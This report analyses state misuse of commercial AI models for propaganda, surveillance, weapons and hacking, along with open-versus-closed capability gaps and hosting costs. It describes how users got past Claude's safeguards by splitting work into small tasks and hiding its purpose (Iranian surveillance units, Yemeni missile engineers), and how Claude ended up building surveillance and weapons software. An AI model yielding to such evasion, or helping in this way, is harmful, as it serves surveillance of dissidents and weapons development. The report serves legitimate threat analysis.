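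Some Russian operators hardly used AI for their main content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community with an index of national "sovereignty" that favors Russia. Its promoters in Russia used ChatGPT for social media posts, but when OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website, it found that 34 were copied from other publications. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds some outside confirmation, reporting that the institute listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

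OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a more successful front, the Social Research Center in Latin America. Its Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees did much of the centre's research themselves and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI's report also covers an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

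Both companies rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. The two campaigns in OpenAI's October report received a four and a five (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

| Operation | Main work done by the model | Breakout category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs | Comments, cartoons, work reports | 1 | OpenAI |
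| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Promotional posts | Low 3 | OpenAI |
| Iranian propaganda bodies | Plans, manuals, posts | 3 | Anthropic |
| Rybar network (Russia) | Posts and comments | High 3 | OpenAI |
| Radio Lengo Songo (Russia) | Scripts, personnel work | 4 | Anthropic |
| Invented journalists (Iran) | Articles under false names | 4 | Johnson |
| Social Research Center (Russia) | Internal reports | 5 | Bot Mutiny |

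The operations that reached the most people had a radio station, contacts at news outlets or paid local staff. Operations that relied on new social media accounts mostly failed, however good their text was. In one update, the Chinese police user counted more than 50,000 posts across over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts received more than 300 shares or comments.

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

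### Engineers of surveillance systems

Models probably made a bigger difference to state users who needed software, because a small office can rarely find a team of programmers at short notice.

Two Iranian surveillance units had 16 Claude accounts between them. One unit belonged to an organisation that had offices across the provinces and claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets, and selected 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. It also had Claude build a web interface for Arman, a case-management system in which both units kept files on people's beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts. The other unit, based in Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering. Its main product was a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social media users.

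Claude refused when the units openly asked for profiles or propaganda, but it helped with many of their requests for surveillance software. Anthropic saw a similar pattern with another Iranian user, who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less reliable when the user divided the work into smaller tasks.

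By the time Anthropic banned the two units, the Qom unit had released its extension. Arman is probably a government system, and it had working code before Claude built the new interface, so the bans are unlikely to have shut it down.

The consultant in Mali gained the most, because one Claude subscription was enough to do work that would normally take a team. The resulting platform, Lakana 360, covers all three of the country's mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the component that writes the dossiers has the check for one switched off by default. Anthropic doesn't mention any refusals by Claude.

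The platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban did not affect it and came too late to help the people whose phones it covers. The ban may slow repairs and new features, but only until the consultant finds another good coding model.

### Engineers and clerks in weapons programmes

A group in northern Yemen, an area that the Houthi movement has long controlled, used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket and for longer-range missiles. Anthropic doesn't name an organisation. The engineers ran several copies of Claude, with one writing code, another doing research and another reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the engineers hid the purpose of the software and split the work across sessions, and some requests got through.

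The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that it ever fielded a working weapon, which makes it hard to judge how much Claude advanced the project. Claude clearly saved the group from having to find several software engineers, but nobody outside the group knows whether the project would have failed sooner without Claude. Before the ban, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline and needs no outside model. The group can presumably keep testing its designs, but it would need another model or more programmers to replace Claude's help with the code.

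In the Chinese anti-torpedo case, the user had Claude help write a specification for the weapon's control system, a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a presentation for executives. After each draft of the proposal, Claude played a hostile expert reviewer, and the user revised the text to answer the criticism. Claude also used public information to compare the design with American systems, and wrote some of the weapon's software.

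This user had presented themselves as a manufacturer in the American defence sector, and Anthropic mentions no refusals. The user mainly saved time, because several rounds of expert review can take months in a large organisation. They would still have the finished documents after the ban.

Another Chinese user built software for electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and communications. The program ranked an opponent's air defences in the order they should be suppressed. Claude helped develop twelve versions of it, and partway through the user changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army. Anthropic again doesn't mention any refusals.

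The same user ran a self-hosted model on an internal network and connected the software to it. As in Mali, Claude helped build the system and a local model was part of the finished version. Anthropic doesn't name the local model or say how good it was, so we can't tell whether the user could have done all the work with it. But the user had a model beyond Anthropic's control and still chose Claude for much of the programming. After the ban, the user presumably kept the local model and the latest version of the software.

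Some of the weapons cases involved no engineering. The Russian buyer of military and civilian goods was a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude for clerical work such as comparing prices and merging spreadsheets. Claude also helped write briefings for the buyer's director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. In China, a self-described defence intelligence writer with a team of three used Claude to research foreign microwave weapons and draft briefings for senior leaders. Any competent office worker could do these tasks, and they are probably the easiest to move to another model.

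### After the bans

Anthropic's claim that its bans in the weapons development cases "shut down the whole operation" seems too strong. Anthropic can see that work has stopped on Claude, but not whether the Yemeni engineers are still running simulations or whether the Chinese researcher is now using the local model for the programming. Klein told Axios, without giving figures, that some users had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble.

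The timing of a ban affects how much it achieves. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets. But the likely vendor, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, had been selling a similar product by 2023, before it could have had much help from Claude. The ban may have delayed a new version, but the company could still sell the existing one.

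The platforms that distribute propaganda may be able to do more against it than the companies that make the models. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, but according to the Chinese police user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within a few days. The posts that OpenAI could still find had almost no audience. The most popular meme it found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views.

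## The capability gap

The Chinese researcher who built electronic warfare software had a self-hosted model but still gave Claude much of the programming, presumably because Claude was better at it. If other state users choose American models for the same reason, blocking their access should do some good, since they would have to use worse ones.

It is hard to say how much worse, partly because most published comparisons measure something slightly different.

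### What to compare

For a given user and task, the capability gap is the performance of the best commercial model the user can reach, minus the performance of the best model the user can run, with the same tools and budget:

*gap = P(best model the user can reach) − P(best model the user can run)*

P can be any measure of success on the user's own task, such as the chance of finishing it. Suppose Claude would complete a piece of surveillance software seven times out of ten, and a self-hosted model five times out of ten. The gap is then 20 percentage points, though for a simple translation it may be zero.

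Safeguards limit which of a model's capabilities a user can access. If a model refuses a request every time, its performance on that request is zero, however capable it is. Users who want to run a model themselves also need the hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December 2026, is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, so it needs a cluster of expensive chips. A Chinese office without such chips can pay a Chinese company to run the model, which is nearly as good as running it in-house because no American provider can cut off access.

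A fair comparison between models has to give them the same tools, because a model gets much more done inside a good agent program than in a chat window. It also has to give them the same budget, because a cheap model can make many attempts for the price of one attempt by an expensive model.

A banned user's capability gap is the difference between the commercial model it loses and the best model it can still use, which is not the same as the gap between countries' best models. Iran has no model near the frontier, but an Iranian office with enough chips can download a Chinese one, so its gap may be about the same as a Chinese office's. When an American lab builds a stronger model and keeps it private, the United States pulls further ahead, but foreign users lose no more from a ban than they did before.

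Public benchmarks can also mislead because they mostly test mathematics, science and programming, while many state users want summaries of foreign news in the right official style.

### Months behind the frontier

Nobody seems to have measured the gap for a state user. Researchers usually measure it as a lag, the time since a closed model, whose maker keeps the weights private, first matched today's best open-weight model.

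Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its Chinese maker, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November. For users who self-host, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so self-hosters in any country would probably do best with a Chinese model.

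Other general measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months and compares the gap in ability to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese lab Zhipu released in June 2026, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

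The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, and reports that DeepSeek puts V4 roughly level with much newer American models. The suspicion is reasonable, but the longer lags also have an innocent explanation. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes by accident when the questions get into its training data. State users' tasks aren't in any public test, so the private results are probably a better guide to what those users would lose.

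A lag in months says little about which jobs a user could no longer do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts it into task length, using data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla finds a lag of about 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can manage doubles about every 5.5 months, so the ratio between closed and open models is

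*2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74*

Closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla concludes that either kind is good enough for jobs of under eight hours. That is a bit generous, because the measure counts a model as able to do a task even if it fails half the time. But captions, translations and daily briefings take a person much less than eight hours, so the gap for that work is probably close to zero. A phone surveillance platform or a missile guidance program takes much longer, although users can divide such a project into small pieces that are easier for a weaker model.

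### Hacking ability

Researchers have measured the capability gap better for hacking than for any other state activity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier.

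It did less well on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was new.

| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Approximate lag | Source |
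|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average for 2026 | Best available | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| Length of task | Best available | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | UK AISI |
| Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |

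UK AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the time open-weight models take to match closed models at hacking has shortened. It is less clear that the gap in ability has narrowed. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. UK AISI then found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than the trend. Such jumps can widen the gap in ability even if the lag stays the same.

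In a joint test in July, Kimi K3 performed well below the best American models on cyberattack tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code and awards partial credit for progress towards a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that gave full control, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

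These figures overstate the gap for most hackers, because the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum ability. A hacker with an ordinary account has to get past those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

Users can also make up for a weaker model by trying more often. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models managed six and seven. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10), about the same as one attempt by a top model. Extra attempts can be very cheap. UK AISI found that one long attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, so one Claude attempt costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek attempts. A year earlier,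 CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind on both cost and performance. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and failed attempts on a real network can get a spy caught.

The July results went out of date quickly. In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking material from the training data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous Kimi had scored only 33%. Kimi K3 scored close to 33% on ExploitBench, so Moonshot may have used the same test. If so, even the 81% score beat July's American average, although American models have also improved since then.

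State hackers can now download a model that writes working browser exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Because Firefox and Chrome are different targets, this doesn't show exactly how far open models have come since Kimi K3's zero out of 41.

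Chinese intelligence agencies may be able to get a better hacking model than the published weights. The 90.5% score suggests that Moonshot had a version with the hacking material left in, and these agencies are better placed than anyone else to ask for it, though no public evidence shows that one has done so. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the Chinese government proposed export controls in October that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. Such rules could leave Chinese agencies with better hacking models than Russian or Iranian agencies can download.

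### Premises and predictions

The capability-gap explanation assumes that the user has tasks on which the best American model it can access is clearly better than anything it can run itself, that the user knows this, and that the improvement is worth the trouble of getting access and the risk of exposure. If all three assumptions are true, a sensible user will choose the American model for those tasks.

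The measurements make the first premise plausible for long engineering projects and difficult hacking, but doubtful for office work. They can't show what users know or how they weigh the risk, so the premises about knowledge and risk need to be tested against users' behaviour.

If the gap explains most state use, countries with weaker models of their own should rely more on foreign ones. State users would also reserve American models for their hardest work and choose the strongest version available. They would use American models less as the models they can run themselves improve.

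### Countries with weaker models

None of the leading models in these comparisons comes from Russia, Iran or North Korea, so we expect those countries' services to use foreign models heavily and China's to use them less.

Russia, Iran and North Korea use foreign models. Two Iranian surveillance units relied on Claude, several North Korean groups worked with Gemini, and the Russian group GTG-20006 used Claude throughout its operations. But Chinese users appear to use foreign models just as readily, for hacking, surveillance, propaganda and weapons work, even though China has the best alternatives of the four countries.

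The number of Chinese cases doesn't by itself refute the explanation, because China's security apparatus is so large that a small fraction of its offices could easily produce more cases than all of North Korea's hackers. A fair test would compare the share of each country's AI work that runs on American models, which no provider can see.

A weak domestic industry also only partly explains why Russian hackers use commercial frontier models. It gives them a reason to use a foreign model, but they can choose a Chinese one, as APT28 did when it used Qwen to generate simple commands for its malware.

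Iran fits the capability-gap explanation best. Iranian users evaded Anthropic's ban although they could have downloaded Chinese models freely. The unit in Qom relied on Claude for software engineering, where a better model makes a difference. The unit may have lacked the hardware to run a good open-weight model, but that would also be a capability gap as defined here, since the gap depends on what the user can run.

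North Korea fits this explanation less well. Its groups used Gemini to look up salaries and write excuses for rescheduling meetings, which almost any recent model could do. APT45's thousands of prompts about software flaws fit better, but that work involved known flaws and a lot of repetition, so a cheap model that makes many attempts might have worked too.

### Easy work on American models

The evidence fits the prediction about hard tasks less well. Some state users did bring difficult problems to American models, such as the search for zero-days in Changsha and the rocket guidance software in Yemen (if the engineers there worked for the Houthis). The clearest example is the electronic warfare researcher, who had access to another model.

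But much of the recorded work was easy. A Moscow procurement manager merged spreadsheets with Claude, Russian state media had it write captions, and Chinese offices used it for news briefings. Google found that even hackers most often wanted help with research and troubleshooting. The record consists of the providers' most notable cases, so clerical work is probably even more common in the cases they left out.

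The gap explanation could still hold for users who open an account for a hard task and then use it for everything. Some probably do, such as the user in the anti-torpedo case, who had Claude write both weapons software and a presentation for executives. The explanation doesn't fit the Moscow manager or the state media editors, whose recorded work was almost all clerical or editorial.

### The missing Fable cases

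Anthropic reports that its misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved its less capable lines, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case, which involved copying a model through its outputs, was on the more powerful Fable or Mythos models. If state users wanted the most capable model, more of them should have turned up on Fable and Mythos.

State users may not have needed the strongest models. This is plausible for the people writing captions and briefings, who may not have needed even Opus.

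Anthropic instead attributes the absence of hacking cases to the newer models' safeguards, which greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful hacking work. The Zhipu employees who switched to models with weaker safeguards behaved as this explanation predicts. But they worked for an AI lab, and a hacking group might be more patient.

Timing is another possible explanation. According to Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 came out in early June 2026, so users had less than three months to misuse it before Anthropic's reporting period ended. Investigators may also need time to find those who did, especially careful ones.

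Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways, without success, to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal wanted money and has no known tie to a state, but the case makes it harder to believe that hackers are content with older models. For hacking, safeguards and the short time available seem to explain the missing cases better than a lack of interest.

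If the safeguards work, the gap for hackers is smaller than the benchmarks suggest. The best model they can use in an attack may be an Opus model, even though anyone can pay for Fable, which is stronger. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short hacking tasks, so a hacker who lost access to Opus 4.6 could have downloaded a rough equivalent in June. The gap would be larger for newer versions of Opus and for longer attacks.

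### DeepSeek inside Claude Code

The campaign Hunt.io found on an exposed server in Hong Kong is the hardest case to interpret because the operators combined an American product with a Chinese model. The logs cover 8 to 12 June 2026. According to Hunt.io, Claude Code ran the commands, kept the work going between sessions and handled several tasks at once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the scripts and made the decisions.

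The operators broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and into two Taiwanese companies (a chemical manufacturer and a telecoms equipment maker). They took the names and national ID numbers of Thai government employees, and accessed complaints that Afghan citizens had sent to their government. They also prepared fake copies of two American local government websites, but Hunt.io found no confirmed break-ins in the United States.

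Hunt.io's report names only one model, DeepSeek, though it calls this a two-model split, as if Claude had carried out DeepSeek's plans. The operators most likely ran Claude Code with DeepSeek as the underlying model, as other people do. Some requests may still have gone to a Claude model, but the published account doesn't show that any did.

On that explanation, the operators used good agent software from an American company, but not an American model. Any measure of the capability gap therefore has to compare models using the same tools. Someone who compared Claude in Claude Code with DeepSeek in a chat window would credit Claude with much of what Claude Code does. On the same explanation, banning the operators from Claude would have changed very little, because they were not depending on it.

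The case is evidence that capable hackers don't need an American model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was one of the weaker performers on UK AISI's long attacks, but it was good enough for this operation, partly because of the targets. The operators had scanned more than 5,890 government computers in ten countries for weaknesses, and the break-ins mostly exploited familiar kinds of mistakes, such as passwords and access keys left where outsiders could find them. Attackers who can choose among thousands of targets can pick poorly defended ones, so they don't need a model that can break into the best-defended systems.

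Hunt.io's findings are weaker evidence about states. Hunt.io suspected Chinese operators but named no group, and the operators also targeted payment and billing companies. Deepwatch, a security company summarising the findings, attributed the activity with "high confidence" to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators, which is more confidence than Hunt.io's wording supports.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar pattern in another Chinese-speaking attacker, who relied mainly on DeepSeek. The model ran inside an agent program called Hermes, where it looked for weak points and tried exploits from the internet. The attacker also had Claude Code but used it only to test connections, which Unit 42 took as a sign that they were still comparing products. They may have preferred DeepSeek, or they may have failed to get Claude working through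 their proxy. Unit 42 didn't link this attacker to a government either.

The police reports that OpenAI saw are firmer evidence of state use because they describe officials who had DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. These cases show that Chinese models are good enough for much of the monitoring and at least some of the hacking a state might want to do.

### As open models improve

The last prediction was that state users would drift away from American models as open-weight models improved. Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, but reports of state use grew, and in May 2026 Google described "industrial-scale" use by hackers.

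This seems to count against the explanation, but state users were adopting AI of every kind during that period, so their use of American models could have grown while its share of their AI work fell. The Chinese attackers who relied on DeepSeek would fit that shift, but two cases can't establish a trend. Anthropic's Jacob Klein also said that some users moved to open models because of bans and safeguards. Those users may have left because American models became harder to use, regardless of how good the alternatives were.

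The prediction is also too simple, because the gap for any one task can open and close. When a task is too hard for every model, the gap is zero. It opens when a closed model learns to do the task, and closes when an open-weight model can do it well enough. Hacking tests show part of this cycle. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a demanding test, at the end of 2025. Closed models then began to make progress. By July 2026, Irregular found that Kimi K3 was substantially more reliable over long attacks than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before, although in some tests Kimi K3 still failed to turn a flaw into a proven attack.

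Better open models can end the advantage of American models for some of the jobs state users do while leaving it in place for others. An office that writes daily briefings has probably had a good enough alternative for some time. A team that searches for zero-days may keep wanting the newest closed model as long as it finds flaws that others miss and its safeguards let the team use it.

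## Convenience and the way states organise work

A state can own a good model that most of its employees cannot easily use. The model may be in a ministry's data centre and require approval to use, while a police officer in a provincial city has a report due that evening. According to the convenience explanation, state users choose an American service because it is the easiest way to get the job done, whether or not its model is the best.

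The Chinese police user in the Takaichi case is a good example of this, because police teams already ran DeepSeek and Qwen models that could have polished a status report.

Convenience has four parts, which don't always favour the same model. A subscription may cost less than running a model and may include agent tools that work straight away. An employee can often buy one without approval and may already know the product from civilian work.

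### The cost of running a model

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and the chips that run the model normally have to hold all of them in memory:

*memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

A model with one trillion parameters at 4 bits each needs about 500 GB of memory. A standard AI server has eight GPUs, the chips that do the calculations. At 80 GB each, they hold 640 GB, which leaves about 140 GB for the text the model is processing.

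Real models need a bit more memory. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, has one trillion parameters, according to All Things How's *Kimi K2.6*. Its 4-bit files take up about 594 GB, and Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* puts the chip memory it needs at about 640 GB. That would fill the whole server, so Discoverer uses one whose chips have more memory.

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the eight-GPU server costs $300,000, lasts four years, draws 10 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and takes up half the time of an engineer who costs $80,000 a year. Each year, that comes to $75,000 for hardware, about $9,000 for power and $40,000 for staff, or roughly $124,000 in total.

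OpenAI and Anthropic have sold their top individual plans for $200 a month, so subscriptions for five people would cost $12,000 a year. The office would need about 52 such subscribers before the server became cheaper. With $20 plans, it would need more than 500.

The best open-weight models are now too large for this server. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the earlier model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only 104 billion of them for each piece of text, which makes it faster, but the chips still have to hold them all. The formula gives 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter, but when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded Kimi K3, the files came to 1,561 GB. The files are larger because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits, according to Runpod's *deploying kimi k3 in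 4 bit on a single 8xb300 pod*.

The old server holds less than half of that. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends eight of NVIDIA's much larger B300 chips or eight comparable AMD chips as the easiest option. Hyperstack got the model running on 32 of the older 80 GB chips, which it rents out for $64 an hour in total.

| Arrangement | Approximate cost per year | Number of $200-a-month subscriptions for the same money |
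|---|---|---|
| Five subscriptions | $12,000 | 5 |
| Own server, eight 80 GB chips (one trillion parameters, very tight) | $124,000 | 52 |
| Own server, eight B300 chips (Kimi K3) | $177,000 | 74 |
| Rented, 32 chips of 80 GB (Kimi K3) | $601,000 | 250 |

The B300 row assumes a $500,000 server that draws 14 kilowatts, and every row except the first includes the half-time engineer.

A small office may find it harder to get that engineer than to get the money. When Kimi K3 came out, Runpod could run it only with a ready-made software package, because the model depended on components that had not been released in the normal way. But setup is quick with the right people. Hyperstack's copy was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started.

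### Heavy use

A server costs about the same whether it is busy or idle, but providers charge software customers by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than an average English word. The cost comparison therefore changes as use grows. Northflank (2026) lists Moonshot's price for Kimi K3 as $15 per million output tokens.

An office that rewrites 30 news articles a day as official briefings of 2,000 tokens each produces 60,000 tokens a day, which cost 90 cents at Moonshot's price. The provider also charges for the articles the model reads and for its reasoning, but even a bill ten times as large would be only $9 a day, too little to justify buying a server.

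Agents use far more tokens. The B300 server costs $177,000 a year, the price of about 12 billion output tokens, or 375 per second around the clock. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* describes a setup that gives each user about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, eight agents writing continuously would justify the server's cost.

The real threshold is probably lower, because an agent rereads its notes and earlier results at almost every step. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for text that its system has recently processed. If an agent rereads 100 tokens for every token it writes, the reading costs twice as much as the writing, and three busy agents are enough to reach the threshold. A hacking group that runs agents around the clock could therefore save money with its own server, but a propaganda desk almost certainly couldn't.

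Stolen access also changes the cost, since somebody else pays. Anthropic describes criminals who took a victim's API key and ran their attacks on it for about three weeks.

All this explains why an office would rather use a hosted model than run its own, but not why it would choose an American host. A Chinese office can buy Kimi K3 from Moonshot by the token, without running a server or getting around a regional ban.

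### Tools and habits

American companies may have had an advantage in agent tools such as Claude Code. The Chinese municipal cyber police unit only had to add its own "skills" (saved instructions that an agent can reuse) for jobs such as pulling data from a browser. Building a comparable agent program from scratch would be a major software project.

But users can often keep the tool and change the model. Moonshot tested its Kimi K3 model in several agent programs, and on the company's own coding benchmark K3 scored 73.7 in Claude Code and 72.9 in Moonshot's Kimi Code. Attackers can also download free frameworks such as PentAGI, which Anthropic found several hackers using. By late 2026, the appeal of ready-made tools was therefore a weaker reason to pay for Claude, though still a good reason to install Claude Code.

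Habit is harder to prove as a reason, because logs rarely record what someone used in their last job. The documented users include the Changsha students and people who did commercial work on the same accounts. They probably learned these tools the way other programmers did and kept using them for government work.

Some of the questions also look like habit. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a suspected Chinese hacker who used Gemini for help with unfamiliar technology, including cloud systems and Kubernetes, a program for managing software across many computers. The hacker had stolen credentials for an Amazon cloud account and used Gemini to research how those credentials worked. An ordinary system administrator would ask a chatbot much the same questions.

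### Budgets, approvals and contractors

Permission is often a bigger obstacle than money. A $500,000 server usually needs a budget, a tender, a room with enough power and an official's approval. A security service may also have to review any model before it is used with official data. But an officer can pay for a subscription out of pocket without getting approval or telling anyone.

State agencies may get little technical support from central government. The two Iranian surveillance units, for example, separately asked Claude for help with the same faults in their shared case-management system. A central software team could have fixed those faults once for everyone. Apparently, the units had no such team, or found it quicker to ask Claude.

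Contractors have even stronger reasons to rent. A company with a one-year contract doesn't know whether it will win another, so it would rather pay monthly than buy equipment that may soon stand idle. If the client pays a fixed price for a finished system, the contractor also keeps whatever it saves on programmers and translators.

A contractor who pastes government documents into a foreign service saves time, but the government bears most of the risk because its secrets end up on a foreign company's computers. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the person doing the work has different incentives from the person it is for. It could explain why work for a state appears in Anthropic's logs even though the state's leaders would never approve of using Claude.

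Anthropic's published cases offer some support for this. The operator who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria also used Claude to draft bids and brochures offering surveillance platforms to Chinese government bureaus. That looks like a business competing for public contracts, but Anthropic doesn't say whether any client knew the operator used Claude or had a rule against it.

### LAMEHUG

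Malware used against Ukraine in 2025 makes it unusually easy to distinguish capability from the other explanations. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, calls it LAMEHUG, and Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL. *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025) reports that CERT-UA learned on 10 July 2025 of emails to government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry official and had the malware in an attachment. CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 with moderate confidence.

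The malware got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on Hugging Face. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, found that one version posed as an AI image generator and requested a picture from a second hosted model while it collected the victim's files.

Qwen2.5-Coder is a small open-weight model. With 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, it needs about 16 GB of memory, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. Russian military intelligence could certainly have run it. A self-hosted copy would have been as capable as the hosted model because the files are the same, so APT28 must have had another reason to use the host.

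Convenience is a plausible reason for APT28's use of a model hosted on Hugging Face. The model had to be reachable from an infected computer in a Ukrainian office. To host it themselves, the group would have had to set up and maintain a suitable internet server, and the server's address in the malware would have given investigators a lead. Hugging Face was already online, and traffic to it looked legitimate.

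Two details fit the convenience explanation less well. First, by Simonovich's count, APT28 used about 270 access tokens, the credentials that let software into a Hugging Face account. Collecting that many, probably by theft, takes some effort and suggests that the group expected to lose a few. Second, it would have been easier not to use a model at all.

That second point suggests that LAMEHUG was an experiment. Simonovich judged the malware a proof of concept because the code was basic, did little to hide its use of AI and existed in several versions. MITRE, an American research organisation, took a similar view, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. People testing an idea usually use whatever is easiest to get, so convenience could still explain the choice. But an experiment is weak evidence of what APT28 would choose for an operation it needed to keep running for years.

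### What American agencies buy

The United States spends more on its military than any other country, yet its defence and intelligence agencies buy frontier models from companies. In June 2025, the Department of Defense gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to prototype military and administrative uses. In July it announced contracts with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI. Intelligence agencies had been able to use Claude since late 2024, through the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud.

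The government also made these models easy for ordinary employees to get. In August 2025, its central purchasing agency negotiated one-year offers of ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency and Gemini for 47 cents. That December, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offered Gemini to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

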